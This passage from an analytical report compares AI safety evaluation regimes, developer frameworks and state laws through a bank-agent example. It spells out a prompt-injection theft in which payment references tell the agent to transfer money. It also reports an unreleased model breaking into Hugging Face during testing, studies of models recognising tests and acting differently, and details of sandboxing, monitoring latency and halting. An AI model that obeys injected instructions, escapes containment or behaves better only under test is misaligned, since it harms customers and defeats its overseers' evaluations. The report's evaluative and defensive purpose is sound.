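| Internal use | Covered if the model adds significantly to the risk of sabotage or automated research | Covered by the review before staff use, alignment tests and close monitoring | Reviews cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities |
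| Who reviews the results | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; outsiders must review some reports | An internal advisory group recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees | An internal governance body approves a safety case |
| After release | Filters, bug bounties and intelligence on threats; later reports cover changes to safeguards | Protection against misuse and misalignment, with procedures for responding to incidents | Continued checks for critical levels; some monitoring tools are still in development |

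Anthropic's triggers for assessing its models have become less mechanical. Its 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made staff run frequent tests instead of improving them. The current policy drops the compute trigger and relies more on judgment about whether a model is "significantly" more capable or more dangerous. Outsiders would find this judgment much harder to check than a fourfold increase in compute, which they could have checked if Anthropic had published the figures.

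Internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Anthropic has to cover at least the internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When it finds that an unreleased model adds significantly to the risk, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The deadline runs from when the company reaches that conclusion, as with incident reports under the EU Code, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment and the company's monitoring of how its staff use models.

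Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use and described its fuller risk assessments. Google DeepMind's internal governance body has to approve the safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and a stronger security standard but finds the governance section thin, with little accountability to outsiders.

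Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. Roughly once a year, a third party separately checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but this review, like an ISO audit, does not cover whether the models are safe.

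OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Working inside the company should help assessors find problems that a finished report would leave out, though the programme is still a pilot.

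### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

Most frameworks began as rules about releasing models. OpenAI's newer procedures apply earlier, partly because one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are trained without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35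 seconds of an order. Once staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After public release, OpenAI must also guard against misuse by customers.

Stopping a model quickly is of little use if its worrying actions are detected slowly. The monitoring OpenAI described in August uses classifiers, small programs that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI aims for alerts within 30 minutes. If detection took the full 30 minutes and staff ordered a halt at once, the 35-second stop would make up only about 2% of the total time. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a job needs, so OpenAI has an incentive to limit it. In August, OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

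OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer worried about hacking could argue that its model can't break into well-protected systems, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but OpenAI could no longer make it for Astra once the model reached Critical, so it had to rely on safeguards and on evidence about how the model is inclined to behave. Such evidence is weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested.

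OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. This seems a fair description of the difficulty, but treating full safety cases as an aspiration also means OpenAI can continue training with a document that falls short of one.

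### Grading the frameworks from outside

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the assessors gave a score, quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

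Many of the criteria concern whether a framework connects its tests to its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues look for pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection. The developer in the EU example might require its filter to stop at least 99% of a red team's attempts to get help with an attack if the model can exploit half of 200 known software flaws. The company should be able to explain why a 99% filter keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and should commit to pausing if it can't build one.

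Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table gives the median for each group of criteria and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
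| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies could improve most quickly on governance, where some already have good arrangements that others could copy. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where combining the best existing practices would give a score of only 39%.

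The companies' frameworks were weakest in areas that directly affect safety evaluation. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already named, so they might test thoroughly for biological weapons but miss a new danger. None reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance, because they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do and offered few safeguards they could use. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

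This exercise works like a maturity model applied by outsiders, so it shares some of the same weaknesses. A respectable total can hide a zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they score whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that companies may not do what they have written. A company's score therefore depends on how detailed its document is and may not reflect how carefully it tests.

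The standard is also open to dispute. It comes from SaferAI, where all six contributors to the study worked, so a company that manages risk differently could lose marks even if its method works. The peer ceiling shows that at least one company was willing to make each commitment, but no company has tried to keep all of them at once.

The scores are a year old, and all three companies in the comparison above have since changed their policies or procedures. Anthropic would probably lose marks today for dropping its unconditional pause, and might gain some for its Risk Reports and outside reviews. The study's more lasting criticism is that companies often use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important decisions, such as pausing. An outsider can't tell whether a company has broken a promise worded this way, which matters more now that some promises have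 legal force.

### What state laws add

Three US states have passed laws on the largest frontier developers. The details below about New York's and Illinois's laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
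| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties to the other two laws, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal use and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers still choose their own thresholds and tests, and they have an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promises a particular test by a particular date is easier to fine than one that promises to test "as appropriate". The Illinois audits could make vague promises harder to sustain if auditors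 insist that companies explain what they mean.

The commitments that a regulator can enforce may be in a company's compliance documents rather than its best-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for the California and EU laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight.

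The companies are also working on their own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would build a voluntary effort with other frontier developers, with or without government support. The commitment doesn't include any specific evaluation, threshold or testing schedule. OpenAI also backed two California bills that could matter more to evaluators, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The auditor standards would also help with the annual Illinois audits, which will be of little use if auditors can't tell a strong test from a weak one.

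## How the practices compare

A bank that wanted to know whether its customer-service agent was safe could use any of the seven approaches in the earlier sections. They differ in what they examine, when they examine it, and what follows from a bad result, so the bank would learn something slightly different from each.

| Case | What is evaluated | Trigger | Methods named | Pass criterion | Who does it | Evidence required | Consequence of failure |
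|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | An AI system in its setting | Before deployment, then "regularly" | Simulation, stress tests, red teaming, live monitoring | Residual risk within the user's own tolerance | Staff outside the front-line team "and/or" independent assessors | Test conditions, results and uncertainty, all voluntary | None from NIST; the user should repair, restrict or stop the system |
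| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Planned intervals and significant changes | Verification and validation, monitoring, event logs, audits | The standard's requirements and the organisation's own criteria | Internal auditors and an outside certifier | Risk assessment, statement of applicability, test and audit records | Corrective action; possible loss of the certificate |
| Dotan and colleagues' maturity model | A company's practices | The evaluator's choice | Scoring of coverage, robustness and input diversity | None; a score from 1 to 5 | The company or an outsider | Written evidence and reasons for each score | A low score |
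| Microsoft and OWASP maturity models | An organisation's practices | The organisation's choice | Workshops, interviews, questionnaires | Every criterion for a level | The organisation or an assessor | From interview answers to working records | A low level; for some agents, advice not to deploy |
| OCC supervision | A bank's uses of AI, by consequence | Examinations | Testing, validation, monitoring, independent challenge | No figure; safe and sound operation within the law | The bank's own staff, then examiners | Whatever examiners ask to see | Criticism, or enforcement under existing law |
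| EU Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Points during training, release, major changes | Risk modelling, elicitation, red teaming, incident tracking | The developer's own tiers, with a safety margin | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | A Model Report with results and random samples | No release until the risk is acceptable; possible action under the AI Act |
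| Developers' safety frameworks | A developer's most capable models | New abilities, set intervals, internal use or release | Capability tests, red teaming, alignment tests | The developer's own thresholds | The developer, with some outside review | Risk reports or safety cases | Stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt, depending on the policy |

### Who sets the limit and who checks it

In every row, the organisation under evaluation sets the figure for acceptable harm, if there is one. The main difference is how easily the organisation can change that figure after a bad result. Suppose the bank's tests point to losses of £12,000 a month, above its tolerance of £10,000. Under NIST's framework, managers could raise the tolerance to £15,000 the same day without anyone outside the bank knowing. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the change should leave a record that an auditor can question. A developer that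 follows the EU Code would find its limits harder still to change, because the AI Office already has a copy of them.

The practices differ similarly in the evidence they require. One of the documentation questions in NIST's Playbook begins "What testing, if any, has the entity conducted", so a bank that had done no testing could truthfully answer "none". But a developer that gave the AI Office the same answer would break its commitments under the Code.

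Several approaches bring in outsiders, but most of these outsiders read records, so they may miss an attack the bank never considered. Only the EU Code requires outsiders to test the model themselves, with some exceptions.

The approaches with the most detailed instructions for testing also apply to the fewest organisations. The EU Code gives such instructions to a few developers with large research teams, while a bank testing its first agent under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 has to work out most of the details itself. The OCC's approach is in between.

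The choice of trigger matters because updates to the rented model can make the bank's test results outdated. ISO/IEC 42001 and the OCC's framework both account for such updates. The maturity models have no such trigger, so a bank could still advertise its March score in September, after two updates.

The consequences of a failed test also differ between frameworks. A developer that follows the EU Code must withhold the model, but a bank can relax its pass mark under ISO/IEC 42001 or ignore a poor maturity score. If the bank's board wants a failed test to stop a release, it would do best to write that rule itself.

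### One theft, seven approaches

Suppose a thief spends £10 sending one penny to each of 1,000 customers. In the payment reference, the thief writes an instruction for the agent to forward £500 to the thief's account. Over the next day, 200 of these customers ask the agent to summarise their recent payments. The agent obeys the instruction one time in 20, so it makes ten unauthorised transfers and the thief collects £5,000.

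| Case | Would the bank or developer have to test for this? | Would anyone notice it in live use? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No, but the Generative AI Profile recommends red teaming for prompt injection | Probably, if the bank follows the advice on alerts and complaints |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the bank's risk assessment includes the attack and the bank chooses testing as a control | Possibly; the bank would have logs, but it decides what to look for in them |
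| Dotan and colleagues' model | No; evaluators grade how the bank evaluates security | No; evaluators grade how the bank monitors |
| Microsoft and OWASP models | No; higher levels include red teaming, but not this attack in particular | No; assessors grade how the bank monitors |
| OCC supervision | Not by name, but examiners may question the range of the bank's tests | Probably, if the bank watches for rare, serious events in real time |
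| EU Code of Practice | No; a £5,000 theft is far below systemic risk | Only if the bank tells the developer |
| Developers' safety frameworks | No; the thresholds concern what a model can do, not whether a thief can trick it | Unlikely; the developer sees an ordinary request from the bank |

None of the seven would directly force the bank to run this test, but some of them work well together. NIST's Profile would alert the bank's staff to prompt injection. If they then entered it in the risk assessment, ISO/IEC 42001 would require the bank to decide how to treat the risk and to carry out the controls it chose. An examiner could ask to see the results, since the OCC's framework covers both payments and customer service. But if nobody at the bank has heard of prompt injection, the later checks may find nothing wrong.

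Whether the bank notices the theft depends on what it counts. Its alert for double payments would not go off, because the agent made each payment only once. The rule suggested earlier, which pauses payments when several customers pay the same new account, would fail if the thief used ten accounts. The bank might then first learn of the theft from customers.

The developer is well placed to reduce the risk, because a model that was better at ignoring instructions in payment references would protect every bank that rents it. However, neither the EU Code nor the developers' own frameworks would require it to do this for the sake of one bank's £5,000, though a contract with the bank might.

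The maturity models grade only the bank's procedures, so a high grade would not show that anyone had tried this attack. A high grade is more useful for predicting how the bank would deal with a second theft than whether it would prevent the first. After the first theft, a bank with mature procedures should find the cause quickly, add the attack to its tests and check its other agents for the same weakness.

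### Two mappings of the wider guidance

Seven cases are a small sample of the guidance on AI, and two research teams have tried to map much more of it. Crichton, Reddy and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered recommendations from 52 documents by governments, standards bodies, industry groups and others, and merged those that overlapped (*Harmonizing AI Guidance*, 2025). This reduced 7,741 recommendations to 258, in 34 topic areas, according to the follow-up guide, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026).

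The 34 topics cover nearly everything an organisation does with technology, including door locks. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* estimates that an organisation would otherwise need at least seven frameworks for similar coverage. Each recommendation has an "AI score" to help show where new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do.

Testing has one topic, "Test & Evaluation", in the safety category. Monitoring is split between "Performance Monitoring", also under safety, and "Monitoring", under detection and response. Red teaming has no topic of its own. Going by the reference codes in the follow-up guide, there are at least eight recommendations on test and evaluation, five on performance monitoring and eight on monitoring, compared with an average of between seven and eight across all 34 topics. Testing therefore doesn't obviously dominate the list, but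 merging would hide how often the source documents recommend it. If 40 documents all recommended testing before release, the merged list might contain a single recommendation.

The second team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept similar items from different documents separate. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 and extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a harm less likely or less severe. They grouped the mitigations from four documents, tried the groups on a new document, and revised them where something didn't fit. After three rounds they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which held all but 16 of the mitigations.

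They also tried using language models to extract the mitigations. The models sometimes invented, combined or left out items, so people did the extraction and made the final classification decisions.

The largest category was operational processes, with 295 mitigations (36%). Governance and oversight had 248 (30%), transparency and accountability 171 (21%), and technical and security measures 101 (12%). The table gives the subcategories closest to safety evaluation.

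| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Third-party system access | 19 | 7 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

Testing and auditing had the most mitigations of the 23 subcategories. Monitoring ranked fourth, with well under half as many. It ranked joint eighth by number of documents, appearing in nine of the 13.

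The gap between testing and monitoring depends partly on how the categories are defined. Monitoring, incident response and incident reporting together have 110 mitigations, compared with 127 for testing and auditing. The testing figure also includes compliance audits, and some of those mitigations may apply after release. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that testing overlaps with other subcategories, such as risk management and third-party access. The figures suggest that writers of guidance give more attention to testing and auditing than to monitoring, but they don't show that organisations do two and a half times as much testing and auditing as monitoring.

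There is no separate figure for red teaming. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use the term for work by different people, with different methods and purposes, so a single count would have treated very different exercises as equal. At one bank, for example, red teaming might mean two employees typing rude messages for an afternoon, and at another, outside specialists attacking the payment tool for a month.

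### Testing and monitoring in the CSET guide

The 2026 guide turns the 258 recommendations into steps that a team can carry out. Crichton and colleagues split each recommendation into pairs of an action and a subject. For example, a recommendation to state the organisation's mission and develop a strategy became "articulate mission" and "develop strategy". This produced 814 pairs, which they grouped into 232 steps. For each step, the guide suggests which teams to involve and links to more detailed material from a collection of over 1,200 resources.

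The guide has slightly more headings under "Monitor" (18) than under "Test" (15). The headings range from business continuity and employees' skills to the behaviour of the system. Red teaming appears under the Test headings for security controls, model capabilities and system security.

System security is the Test heading most relevant to the bank's agent. Crichton and colleagues recommend evaluating a system against AI-specific attacks, with red teaming particularly for agents. They also recommend fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. The bank could generate thousands of odd payment references and have the agent summarise them. This would probably expose crashes and garbled summaries, but random text is unlikely to form a convincing order to send £500, so the bank would still need people or programs to write such orders deliberately.

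Under system safety, the guide recommends testing the system in the setting where people will use it, instead of testing only the model. It also recommends trying every update in an isolated environment before release. The people who approve the release then compare the results with the organisation's risk tolerance. Crichton and colleagues suggest that these approvers consider "if-then" commitments made in advance. For example, the bank might commit to launching the agent without the payment tool if the agent obeys a hidden instruction even once in 60 attempts.

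The Monitor steps include a way to catch the theft that the bank's rules on recipients would miss. Crichton and colleagues recommend monitoring how a model's outputs relate to its inputs for signs of an attack. Here, the customers asked for a summary and the agent made a transfer. A rule that holds any payment the customer didn't ask for could stop the first £500, however many accounts the thief had opened. The rule would need a reliable way to tell what the customer had asked for. A second language model could do this, but it might be open to the same trick if it also read the payment reference.

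Other steps include recording the system's normal behaviour, detecting failures in real time when a system acts with some autonomy, and looking for misuse spread across several accounts.

The guide also recommends testing the monitoring and alerting systems. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems according to the consequences of failure, includes an independent test of this kind. The bank could send a penny with a harmless instruction to a dummy account every month and check that the alert reaches a person. Under *R-BED*, an incident also leads to new test scenarios and can invalidate earlier evidence. After the theft, the bank could not rely on its old security results until it had repeated the tests with the new attack included.

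The guide has no pass marks, so the figure of 60 attempts would be the bank's own. Crichton and colleagues call their guidance a baseline for any sector and plan to adapt it to particular uses in a later phase. They also recommend that organisations first assess themselves with a maturity model, such as OWASP's. This order seems sensible, because a bank that found it had no one to read alerts could fix that before buying more elaborate monitoring.

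### One control for several frameworks

A bank that followed several of these approaches separately would repeat much of the work. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, tried to avoid this duplication with a shared list of 42 controls. They linked each control to the risks it reduces and to the legal or other requirements it helps to meet.

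The main example is a control for documenting AI systems. An organisation records where its training data came from, how the system works and how its parts interact. It can use the records to help meet documentation requirements in the EU AI Act, Colorado's 2024 AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The records also reduce some risks directly, for instance by making people less likely to use the system for something it cannot do safely.

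Eisenberg and colleagues started with more than 100 controls, at least one for each of their 50 risk scenarios, and merged them into 41. On average, each control addressed about four scenarios. The control for adversarial testing and red teaming addressed eight, the most of any control. They then checked the list against the Colorado law and found that it covered every requirement except disclosing algorithmic discrimination. To fill the gap, they added a 42nd control for responding to incidents in general.

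A shared control still needs different details for different rules, and Eisenberg and colleagues call these details its configuration. For example, a New York City law on hiring software requires a particular calculation of whether the software disadvantages some groups. A company can use the general fairness-testing control but must add that calculation.

The bank could treat its red teaming in the same way. Suppose it makes 60 attempts to get the agent to obey a hidden instruction. To make one record useful for several purposes, it would include:

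- the test conditions and the uncertainty in the result, for NIST's framework;
- the pass mark and the date the bank set it, for the ISO auditor;
- proof that the team repeats the exercise on a schedule, for a maturity assessment;
- who designed the attacks, and why 60 attempts were enough, for a bank examiner.

This would save the bank work and probably improve the test, because the record would have to satisfy the most demanding reader on each point. However, any mistake in the test would affect all four readers. If the red team never thought of payment references, for example, every reader would receive the same incomplete record.

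The evidence for the framework is still limited. Eisenberg et al. mostly consulted their own colleagues. They used language models to draft the instructions for each control, and experts then reviewed the drafts. They don't estimate how much any control reduces risk. They also warn that an organisation could use the framework and still fail to meet its obligations, so it also needs independent evaluation.

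### The limits of counting

Counts like those from CSET and MIT measure how much attention a subject gets, based on how many documents raise it and how many separate recommendations they make about it. These counts are useful for finding omissions. The bank could go through the 33 Test and Monitor headings in the CSET guide, mark those it has no records for, and ask whether it has a good reason for each gap.

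Counts of mitigations are a poor guide to depth, because they depend on how writers divide up their advice. Saeri and colleagues extracted 203 mitigations from NIST's Generative AI Profile and only 16 from the third draft of the EU Code, although the final Code is much more specific than the Profile about how to run an evaluation. NIST's Profile and one UK government paper together supplied 45% of the mitigations in their scan, so the totals could have been quite different if either document had grouped its advice into longer items.

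The documents are not independent. Eisenberg and colleagues built their list of risks partly from NIST's framework and an earlier MIT collection of AI risks, and their framework is in turn one of the 13 documents in the MIT-led scan. Some of the 12 documents that recommend testing or auditing may therefore be repeating each other.

Crosswalks between frameworks have a similar weakness. *R-BED* comes with one that links it to 51 of the 72 outcomes in NIST's framework, but some of those links are partial, so the count does not show 71% coverage. *R-BED* makes no claim of coverage or conformity. Like NIST's own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, this crosswalk is more useful as an index than as a measure of coverage.

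Judging quality requires more specific questions. Stelling and colleagues graded developers' safety frameworks, and their criteria for red teaming included how much time, access and resources the team had, why these were adequate, and whether the team had the expertise to recognise a new hazard. They also looked for a commitment to revise the company's risk analysis after unexpected findings. A bank that gave two employees an afternoon for red teaming and a bank that gave specialists a month could both report having done it, but only the second would be likely to do well on these questions.

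Even a careful team may have to work with weak methods. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a December 2024 workshop, warns that evaluation methods have not kept up with changes in AI. NIST describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring after release as "nascent", so the nine documents in the MIT-led scan that recommend monitoring may be recommending something few people yet know how to do well.

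Saeri and colleagues say that the frequency of a mitigation does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. The gap between mention and adoption can be large. In the 2022 research behind Dotan and colleagues' model, far more large companies announced work on ethics than reported keeping an incident log. To measure adoption, researchers would have to ask organisations for dated test results and monitoring records, which many would be reluctant to hand over.

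## Where guidance on testing before release is thin

Guidance on AI gives more space to testing than to monitoring, but a bank that followed all of it would still have to guess how many tests to run and how far to trust the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, sorts such gaps by cause: experts have not agreed on a method, AI companies' practice fits badly with risk management in other industries, or experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations have not done it.

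| Gap | Cause, according to Ziosi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Setting limits on risk that relate to actual harm | Poor fit with established risk management |
| Applying those limits consistently across developers | Adoption |
| Keeping tests valid as models improve | No consensus |
| Predicting real-world effects from test results | No consensus |
| Considering how people set up and use a model, as well as what it can do | Adoption |
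| Giving outside testers enough access without leaks or misuse | No consensus |
| Keeping outside testers independent | Adoption |

These labels are the reviewers' own judgments, but the distinction matters for regulators because they can reasonably require a practice that experts agree on, whereas requiring an unproven method may only produce paperwork.

### How much testing is enough

NIST, ISO and the EU Code all leave the number of tests to the user. By the rule of three, if an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because an agent that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, the bank therefore needs about 300 tests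 without a failure, and to rule out 1 in 100,000 it needs about 300,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar calculations to defend benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) against critics who consider them nearly worthless. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but far too small for rare harms. If a developer claims that its new model gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 requests, down from once in 1,000, a clean result on AdvBench does little to support the claim, because a model with the new rate would pass all 520 requests about 77% of the time and one with the old rate 59% of the time. For the rarest and most catastrophic harms, Kaur wants developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

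The calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption holds when somebody is attacking the system. Suppose the bank's red team makes 3,000 attempts to slip the agent an instruction in a payment reference, and none works. If the attempts consist of 30 basic tricks in 100 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to whether a trick works, the team has tested only 30 things. The upper limit is then 3/30, or 10% of such tricks, instead of 0.1%. Even that assumes the thief picks tricks at random. A real thief would search for one that works and use it on every customer, so the agent's failure rate could quickly rise from close to zero in ordinary use to close to 100%.

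Counting successful attacks can mislead too. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold. But if it instead succeeds 85% of the time against a safe agent, one failure raises those odds by only 50%. Kaur therefore recommends judging an attack by how well it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. The bank could check this by trying its attacks on an old version of the agent that it knows is vulnerable, and then on the repaired version.

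General frameworks leave the number of tests open because they cover such different systems, but they could require every organisation to state the lowest failure rate its tests could rule out. Drug regulators similarly expect a trial to be large enough to support the claim based on it.

A failure rate also needs a limit to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. Test flights alone could never show that an aircraft meets this limit, because they would have to last three billion hours without such a failure. Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power therefore also trace possible accidents back to the faults that could cause them. The bank can use part of this method by testing the login check, the £500 limit and the block on repeat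 payments separately, although it can't separate the language model into parts in the same way.

Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which do not account for how likely people are to be harmed. The EU Code requires measurable risk tiers, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for giving developers too little guidance on how to implement them.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

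A large test with a clear pass mark can still give the wrong answer if its conditions are unrealistic. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later give it.

Models can also often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five short questions about where a record came from. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

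They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. If that trend continues, the models with the most dangerous abilities will also be the best at spotting tests.

The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues caution that a model with this ability may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or may not act on the answer. It could also hide what it has recognised. The public records may differ from any company's real traffic. Some of the signal also came from the writing style of whichever model had produced the record, and the researchers could only partly correct for this effect.

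Other evidence suggests that models notice tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. Telling two records apart, remarking on a test and behaving differently in one are separate things, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

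A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hide an ability, or take more risks because it expects no real consequences. At the bank, all the test customers might have invented names, perfect spelling and accounts opened on the same day. If the agent is more careful with them than with real customers, even 30,000 clean test conversations would be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

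If models can recognise a test, clean results are the main problem, because a failed test still gives engineers something to investigate. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how easily models recognise a test alongside its result. Their tool works with widely used evaluation software, so a framework could include this reporting now, although nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop models recognising tests.

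### Risks that benchmarks leave out

Even valid tests help only with the risks they cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared public benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that the EU Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The study used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Large developers had reported using five of them, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. To sort the questions by what they tested, the study used a language model, after checking that its labels mostly matched those experts had given to a sample of 597.

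On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and 31.2% for unreliable performance. A question could count under more than one heading. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. The researchers then grouped the headings under the Code's four named risks.

| Systemic risk | Share of questions | What the questions mostly test |
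|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination and social bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | Harmful or illegal behaviour in general; only 17 questions test knowledge of these threats |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Illegal behaviour in general; only 31 questions test hacking ability |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Mostly knowledge of ethical theories |

The figure for manipulation is less reassuring than it looks because Prandi and colleagues treated a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination, and hallucination as a component of manipulation. Getting a historical date wrong doesn't indicate whether a model could persuade an official to make a bad decision. The researchers also added together the totals for each heading, so a question under two headings counted twice.

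The study's choice of benchmarks, however, probably exaggerates the gap. It left out coding benchmarks and the confidential evaluations that groups such as METR carry out for developers. Its own survey lists SecureBio's biosecurity tests as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but those tests are not among the six benchmarks. The Code also doesn't rely on public benchmarks. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, developers must assess the four named risks in any case, and they can design their own tests to do so. The study is good evidence that high scores on these six benchmarks would not demonstrate compliance, but it can't show how much testing developers do in private.

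Newer work has filled some of the gap. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, organised 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace with invented documents and some pressure to finish the task. These changes make it harder for a model to do well by remembering published questions.

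Models lost between 14 and 37 points on the researchers' scale, where higher scores mean safer responses, when the researchers counted only the worst response to each item instead of the average. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88 to 73, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72 to 36. Some drop is inevitable, because the worst of several responses can't be better than their average. But the lower score is more relevant to the bank, since a thief can reword a request as often as he likes.

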